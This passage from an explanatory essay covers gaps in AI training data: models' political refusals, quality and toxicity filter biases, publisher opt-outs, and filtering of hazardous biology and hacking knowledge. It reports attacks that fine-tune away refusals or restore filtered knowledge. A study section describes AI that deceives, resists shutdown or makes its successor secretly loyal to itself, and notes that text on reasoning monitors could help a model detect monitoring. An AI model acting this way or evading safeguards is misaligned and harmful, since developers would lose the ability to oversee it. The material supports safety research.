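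| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Board member Nicolas Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, concludes that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries". That describes the pattern fairly, but state media is an unlikely cause. The Board asked all its questions in English, where Chinese or Thai state media would make up a much smaller share of the training text. If a model had learned from a government's propaganda, its answers should also favor that government. But when the models' answers included an opinion on whether to support a government, they were less likely to favor the restrictive ones.

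Caution about the law fits the results better. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, it mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. Models were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. Reasoning that mentioned risk accompanied 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for freer governments. A model could learn this caution from independent reporting, since articles about jailed protesters also show that protest there is dangerous. Post-training could add to it by teaching models to avoid helping users do anything illegal or unsafe.

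The wording of the flyer request may also have encouraged caution. It described a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might be arrested. The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, but the prompts didn't mention that. The Board warns that models might also refuse to help people protest against China in Brisbane, where that is legal, but it didn't test such a request. The limericks involved less obvious danger, and models generally refused them less often than the flyers.

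But the law doesn't explain every result. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about it, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other four free places. Perhaps the model treated anything related to the dispute with China as sensitive.

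The models' explanations don't reliably show the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan on the grounds that it didn't target political leaders "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Board says it can't determine the cause from the models' answers, and that training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions may all contribute. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that several AI companies did not immediately respond to questions about the findings. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that models refuse political questions more often in Chinese than in English, regardless of where their developers are based, although models made in China refuse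 far more overall. The Board couldn't detect that difference between languages because it tested only in English.

The Board wants companies to publish the requests they receive from governments and to tell users when a law has affected an answer. Publishing requests would expose direct government pressure but not caution that a model had picked up from news reports, because no government would have asked for that caution.

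## What quality and toxicity filters leave out

Text also goes missing from training data without government involvement. Before deduplication began, filters removed about 85% of the web documents collected for Dolma 3. Most of these were probably junk, but filters rely on rough signs, such as a forbidden word or a resemblance to certain kinds of writing. Those signs appear more often in some people's writing than in others'.

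### How the filters decide

A word blocklist is the simplest filter. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, excludes every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to a search engine whose makers wanted to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter can remove contraceptive advice as well as pornography.

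Other rules measure simple features of the text, such as length, punctuation and repetition. C4's developers discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark. The punctuation rule would remove much of a typical poem. FineWeb's developers adopted C4's other quality rules but not that one, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a corpus derived from FineWeb. Ettinger and colleagues report that in Dolma 3, limits on length removed 40% of the documents, limits on symbols 22% and limits on repetition 12.5%.

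Language filters estimate the probability that a page is in English. C4 required 99%, but Dolma 3 and FineWeb require only 65%, so a page that mixes English and Spanish is more likely to get into the newer corpora.

The quality classifier for the DCLM corpus, like Dolma 3's, learned from question-and-answer text as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains that DCLM's developers then ranked pages by score and kept a fixed top percentage, such as 10%. But *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that many ordinary web pages are well written. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a helpful, explanatory style, and may give a low score to a good page in another style.

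FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected by a classifier that scores pages for educational value. Llama 3 rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), and the classifier, a smaller program, learned to predict the ratings. Suppose it gives 3.6 to a beginner's guide to how bridges carry weight, 2.2 to the newspaper article about Mill Lane, and 0.4 to a page of hotel offers near a famous bridge. FineWeb-Edu's threshold is 3, so it would include only the guide. A looser version with a threshold of 2 would also include the article.

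Of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, 5.4 trillion pass the filter at a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 trillion pass at 3. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the developers chose 3 because small models trained on the resulting text had the best average test scores. The corpus filtered at 3 has proportionally more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business and entertainment.

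DCLM keeps the pages its classifier ranks highest, so whether a page is kept depends on the other pages in the collection. If the classifier ranked the Mill Lane article 240th out of 1,000 pages, keeping only the top 10% would exclude it, but the same article might be kept in a collection of worse pages.

### Whose writing disappears

C4's blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents, but those documents contained about a fifth of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by subject and found that only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. Some of the others were about medicine, law or politics.

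The researchers also estimated each document's dialect, using a program trained on tweets from known locations. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Some words on the list are insults when outsiders use them but not when members of the group do, and a blocklist can't distinguish the two uses.

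For GPT-3, OpenAI instead used a classifier trained to favour text like Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each factor had a small effect. Doubling local home values, for example, raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

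Gururangan and colleagues used the classifier to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. A filter like this would therefore do little to keep out professionally written propaganda.

These two studies cover C4, from 2019, and GPT-3, from 2020, but audits of newer corpora have found similar losses. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English in 12 open corpora. They found it in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents, about 0.01% of DCLM's and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, so FineWeb-Edu's educational filter seems to have made the dialect about 30 times rarer. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on lightly filtered web text, and 13 gave African American English lower average scores than mainstream white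 English.

The counts are rough, because the team identified the dialect with the same program, which was trained on tweets. When native speakers checked some of the texts it had picked out from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. An educational filter ought to remove such lists, so their removal may account for part of the thirtyfold drop.

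Including more of this text wouldn't necessarily teach a model how African Americans write. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

Dolma 3 came out after this audit, but its filters closely resemble DCLM's, so it probably has similar gaps. Developers may not notice these gaps because they choose filters by test scores. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain much African American English.

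Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters, including C4's blocklist, on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

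These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure how much of all text about each group a developer would lose. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the 500 because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the students would probably have agreed with the filters more often in an ordinary sample.

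### Languages other than English

Filters may leave out a page in a small language because the program that identifies languages doesn't recognise it. Many of the most popular identification programs cover no more than about 200 languages, according to *CommonLID* (2026). Those that cover more are usually trained on religious texts, such as Bible translations, for the smallest languages, and one of them tends to select religious pages when it sorts web text. A corpus built with such a program may contain plenty of scripture and little everyday writing.

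Language identification programs most often mistake a small language for a larger one. *ConLID* (2025) found texts in Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, labelled as 15 different languages. Closely related languages such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are also hard to tell apart. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes a method that raised accuracy on a test of related varieties from 0.53 to 0.72 out of 1.

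The opposite mistake fills a small language's corpus with text in other languages. If 1,000 of 10 million pages are in the small language and a program wrongly adds 0.1% of the rest, the corpus will contain about 10,000 wrong pages and at most 1,000 right ones. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that wrong-language text sometimes makes up more than 90% of such a corpus. Its developers therefore listed words that are common in each small language and rare elsewhere, and removed documents containing none of them. This risked deleting text in English-based pidgins, which share much of their vocabulary with English, so the developers kept pages whose web address pointed to the language.

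Quality standards developed for English sometimes work in other languages. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), German text chosen in the style of FineWeb-Edu produced models no better than unfiltered text did, but a DCLM-style classifier helped. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that an educational classifier gave the best results, although it kept only 137 billion words, compared with 171 billion for the alternative. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a classifier trained only on English examples improved models trained on English and 20 other languages. These are all benchmark results, which don't show whose German or Arabic the classifiers removed.

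A region can also be poorly covered in a language that is well covered overall. C4 has only 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, although India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. Some Indian sites use servers abroad, so the true gap is probably smaller. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found that FineWeb and FineWeb2 contain text from every region it examined on every cultural topic, but over a hundred times as much from some regions as from others.

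### The trade-off over toxic text

A base model trained without insults and obscenity writes less of both, but it also gets worse at recognising them. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured this by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. To filter toxic text, they used Perspective, a tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, and removed documents above a chosen score. For quality, they used a classifier that favours text like Wikipedia and books. The results for C4, compared with a model trained on the unfiltered version, were:

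| Text removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with blocklisted words | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | Not given |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
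| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +7% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +10% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

The blocklist reduced toxic output only slightly more than the classifier set at 0.7, although it removed 50% more text. A developer who wants less toxic output therefore has little reason to use a blocklist.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering by leaving less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the strict quality filter removed even more text and the scores still rose slightly. The team used Perspective both to identify toxic documents and to score the models' output, so the 52% drop partly reflects Perspective's own errors. They also trained each version only once, so differences of about a percentage point could be chance.

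Quality filters made toxic output more common. Books may be part of the reason, because they count as high-quality text but contain a lot of swearing and sex, but removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) also found that most harmful sentences remained after quality filtering. Yet the developers of *Apertus* didn't apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu, because they considered it already filtered. FineWeb-Edu's educational filter may well remove most abuse, since it drops more than 90% of the text, but this would be worth checking.

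For most users, a base model's toxicity matters less than how well a developer can correct it afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained some billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and others on the same text plus up to 25% posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse.

They suspected that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so that suppressing it damages other abilities. If each feature $i$ corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the model's internal signals, its entanglement is

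$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a feature overlaps with no other, to 1, when it shares a direction with another feature. In a tiny test model, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. In the larger models, the team measured how accurately simple programs could detect toxicity from the models' internal signals. Accuracy was on average only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on the most 4chan text.

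The effect on correction was larger. The team gave the models prompts about minority groups and used Perspective to score the toxicity of what they wrote, from 0 to 100:

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
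| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal signals away from toxicity as it writes. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. With medium steering, however, that model's toxicity score was 8.2, lower than the C4 model's under strong steering, and it predicted text about as well.

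Li and colleagues got the best results from steering with about 10% 4chan text, and above that the benefit shrank. They warn that other developers would have to find their own figure. The models were small, all the toxic text came from one forum, and the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model may contain enough abuse even after filtering. Anyone who publishes a base model trained this way would give users the more toxic version without the steering. The argument for including toxic text doesn't extend easily to weapons knowledge, which developers may want to keep out of a model entirely.

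### Text that publishers withhold

Publishers can keep their text away from developers before any filter runs. According to *Consent in Crisis* (2024), new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of the tokens in C4 and other major corpora in less than a year. Websites' terms of service restricted nearly 45%, although they don't block crawlers. The paper predicted that the remaining text would include less news, fewer forum posts and more old material.

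Opting out doesn't remove copies a crawler has already made. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined websites in an image dataset built from Common Crawl and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers suspect that many owners added the instruction only after the crawler had archived their pages. Developers can still train on those old copies, but they won't get the owners' newer pages.

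In Longpre and colleagues' tests, language models' performance fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the training text and the test material, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on two news tasks. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test material didn't remove the effect. Live search can supply recent facts, but only from pages that are open to the search crawler.

Misinformation sites have been much slower than reputable news sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, reputable sites rapidly added restrictions, while the share of misinformation sites with such a ban stayed below 10%.

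Suppose that reputable sites publish 80 of every 100 articles on a subject and misinformation sites publish the other 20. If 60% of the reputable articles and 9.1% of the others disappear, misinformation's share of what remains is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.909}{20 \times 0.909 + 80 \times 0.4} \approx 36\%$$

It has risen from 20% without anyone publishing a new false story. The real shift is probably smaller for any one developer, because a site that bars one AI crawler may admit others, and some developers have been accused of ignoring robots.txt. Paywalls would increase the shift, since they block crawlers that robots.txt allows.

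State outlets benefit in the same way, because governments fund them and often make them free to read. Quality filters are unlikely to reduce this advantage, because state news is usually formal, edited prose.

A developer could pay publishers for the missing articles, or limit how much text on a subject comes from state outlets. Paying is harder for the makers of open corpora, who would need permission to redistribute the articles. In Chinese, at least, a limit based on a list of outlets would miss most state-coordinated text, because it appears on other sites.

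## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Quality filters remove subjects from training data by accident, but a developer can also remove one deliberately so that a model never learns how to do something dangerous. The more common safeguard is to train the finished model to refuse, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who can download the weights can train the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo existing safeguards. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines describes training copies of its own open-weight models to comply with harmful requests, and concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard.

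If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker who removes its refusals still can't get that material from it. The attacker has to supply the missing information, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

### Models trained without dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this on dual-use biology, which has ordinary scientific uses but could also help someone make a weapon. They measured models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics, such as virus genetics.

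To find the documents to remove, the researchers had a language model list 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. They kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which included almost 92% of the web documents. The strictest filter removed the rest, about 35 million documents. Less strict versions passed them to a small classifier, which kept many of them. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

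The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. The team repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second test, the team never showed the models the options together, and instead checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability.

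| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier added throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing in the second test. In the multiple-choice test, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so they either still knew something about the subject or still exploited patterns in the answer options.

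Filtering had no clear effect on general ability. Two of the filtered models had higher average scores than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the gain in the better of the two came from a single test, which asks for the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test also rose by almost ten points after some extra training on multiple-choice questions, so the test is a poor measure of filtering's effect.

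### Putting the knowledge back

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of it but still knew much less than the unfiltered model. They resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of these methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals when a chosen subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about dual-use biology.

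Ten thousand steps is still not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. But the texts in this attack were published papers, so much of that money presumably went to experts for selecting them and writing the questions.

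Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

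The researchers also tried poisoning their own models by having Claude rewrite the papers with false information and adding the results to midtraining. They hoped false knowledge would be harder to replace than missing knowledge. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

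### What AI companies report

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of detector on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, was the most accurate, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so Anthropic used a much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples.

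They also tried having the larger model check what the smaller one had flagged. A model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. The researchers think that real web pages may have differed too much from the artificial documents they used to choose the detectors.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a third:

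$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The drop is real but is only 2.9 percentage points, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology showed no significant loss, though the mathematics results varied with how strict the filter was. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

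OpenAI has used such a filter for models it released. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI says it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data by reusing filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that the company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes filtering in more general terms and mentions personal information and sexual content involving minors.

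None of this shows how well the filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the study's researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" because of competition and worries about copyright.

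AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to InternetUA, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training corpus and the tasks used for reinforcement learning. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. This means it failed twice as often, though it still outperformed the previous Kimi. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing the text from that of removing the practice tasks.

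Other developers have not gone as far. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, but defers filters for individual harms until future models. Thinking Machines calls removing dangerous knowledge through data curation an active research question.

### Costs and limits of filtering

A filter for dangerous biology can easily remove useful biology. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so an article explaining how vaccines work could contain two listed terms and be removed. Letting the classifier decide, with its threshold at 50%, reduced the share of web documents removed from 8.42% to 0.94%. By the classifier's standard, about eight in nine of the documents removed by the keyword list were harmless.

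As with medical poisoning, this loss would barely change scores on general benchmarks. Only four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, are biological. Testing school biology wouldn't do much to detect the loss either if the missing text was about current vaccine research.

More precise filters could reduce the damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Such a filter can remove two sentences on drug doses from a news story about a hospital's finances and keep the rest. Token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other knowledge. Filtered models can still use information in their prompts, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its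 own model could also give approved researchers a version with access to a database of the missing papers.

Filters also miss some dangerous documents. The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but those were mostly scientific papers and rewrites of them as lectures, exams or articles. The list may do worse on forum posts, and an English list would miss much of the same material in other languages. But a few missed documents may not matter much. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can still work when some of the labels are wrong, if the model is trained with enough computing power.

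A filtered model can still learn from its prompt, and how serious this is depends on what else the model can do. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played the problem down, arguing that a person who could find a paper for the model could also read it. O'Brien (2026), the study's first author, has since called this a mistake. Agents now do much more than summarise papers, and O'Brien, who knows how to code, still gets a great deal of help from them in running experiments. An attacker with the right papers could get similar help from a filtered model.

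O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the 2025 paper made it look too promising. The case for filtering is stronger for closed models, since the company can control fine-tuning and block some search results, and filtering limits what an attacker can get by tricking the model.

A more capable model might also work out the missing knowledge. One reader objected to O'Brien that a model trained on no text about bombs could still design one from general physics and chemistry, and that preventing this would require removing those subjects too. Thinking Machines replies that much of biology can't be deduced because it consists of experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents work. According to the company, a model gets these findings from particular documents, though it concedes that strong reasoning might still fill the gaps.

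Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging because filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to predict medical text as well as unfiltered ones. But predicting medical text differs from solving a problem with tools and many attempts. O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to fail eventually as models improve, and has noted that the positive results are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as writing the program. Kimi's high score after filtering is consistent with that, although Moonshot may simply have left a lot of relevant text in the corpus.

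Developers also have to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark's definition, Anthropic wrote its own rules, and Moonshot chose to restrict hacking while keeping general programming. Outsiders can't tell what a company counted as dangerous unless it publishes its rules or the filtered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution, so even in an open project, nobody else can easily check what was lost.

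At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked "why we need to train [models] on everything in the world", according to a comment on O'Brien's post. She suggested that public services might use models built for specific tasks. That would limit what each of those models could do, but people with other aims could still use a general one.

### Text about AI itself

Filtering may be better at removing facts than at changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can't reconstruct a precise finding that appears in only a few documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a bad request. This would explain why filtering helped with biology, even though models trained on some toxic text were easier to correct.

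Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied behaviour that a model might learn from text about AI. Novels, news stories and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this text and then told that it is an AI might behave in the same way.

The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text. For another, a keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile intelligent beings in fiction. The other two received the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and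 other forms.

The test consisted of 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The team wrote artificial documents about situations from the first group of questions, which came from articles and similar sources, but none for the second group, which came from textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

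| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both was not clearly better than only adding good ones. The effect extended to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised what to do in particular situations. In many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action and explains why it won't take it. The filtered model had seen hardly any text about such choices.

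The results for bad behaviour are weaker than the paper's subtitle, *AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, implies. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so rates of 45% and 51% show little preference for it. The bad examples also had no effect on the textbook questions, although their share of the training text was ten times that of the poison in the strongest agent backdoor. An outsider who posted stories about evil robots would probably have very little effect on a model's behaviour.

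The benefit of the good examples remained after post-training, which was the same for all four models and included safety examples. Afterwards, with a system prompt containing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, possibly for the same reason that training on some toxic text makes models easier to correct.

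Developers may not need to include the good examples from the start of training. Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of an existing model's base training, using about a tenth as much artificial text. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout.

The models trained on good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven ability tests. The researchers call this drop minimal, but scores on some tests fell further. For the model that saw the examples throughout training, they fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 85% to 74% on a test of school science. The team couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

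Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting well over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and their models were too weak for a more realistic test. The good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment either, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general.

Removing some text about AI could still be useful for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored.

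### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep a harmful document's subject but change how the text treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used language models and a classifier to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote pages with moderate scores to explain the dangers or the history behind them. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons.

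The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text. After post-training that included safety examples, the models rarely complied with harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless, and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
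|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Deleting everything that looked unsafe made the model slightly worse, while each kind of added text made it better. The team lowered the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining. As a model trained this way writes an answer, a program can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When the team introduced the marker only in post-training, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

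Rewriting can lose information too. One published example turns a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The opening of the conversation mentions neither the town nor the year. If a model were trained only on rewritten pages like this, it might learn that lynching was wrong without learning what happened in Duluth.

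A careful explanation of a dangerous weapons method may still contain the method. Maini and colleagues wanted their models to keep sensitive knowledge and handle it responsibly, while O'Brien and colleagues wanted theirs not to have it. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of a filtered model from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models. A prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could also still get them to comply.

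## China's rules for training data and what its models say

The Chinese government decides what text is harmful, and developers in China have to filter it out of their training data. Chinese models also refuse to answer many questions about Chinese politics or give distorted answers. Filtering alone doesn't explain this, because the best-studied Chinese models have learned many of the facts they withhold.

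### The rules for training data

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must also make sure their training data is lawful. Before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this process, according to *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, a study by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu.

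A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025, sets numerical requirements for these general duties. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but companies have good reason to follow it because it is partly meant to support the filing process. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the drafters.

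Under the standard, a company must check a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. After collecting data, the company repeats the test on what it has collected. The company chooses the sample size, which can affect whether a borderline source passes. With a sample of 100 pages, a site where 4% of pages are prohibited would fail about one time in five.

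"Illegal and unhealthy" information covers 29 risks in four groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
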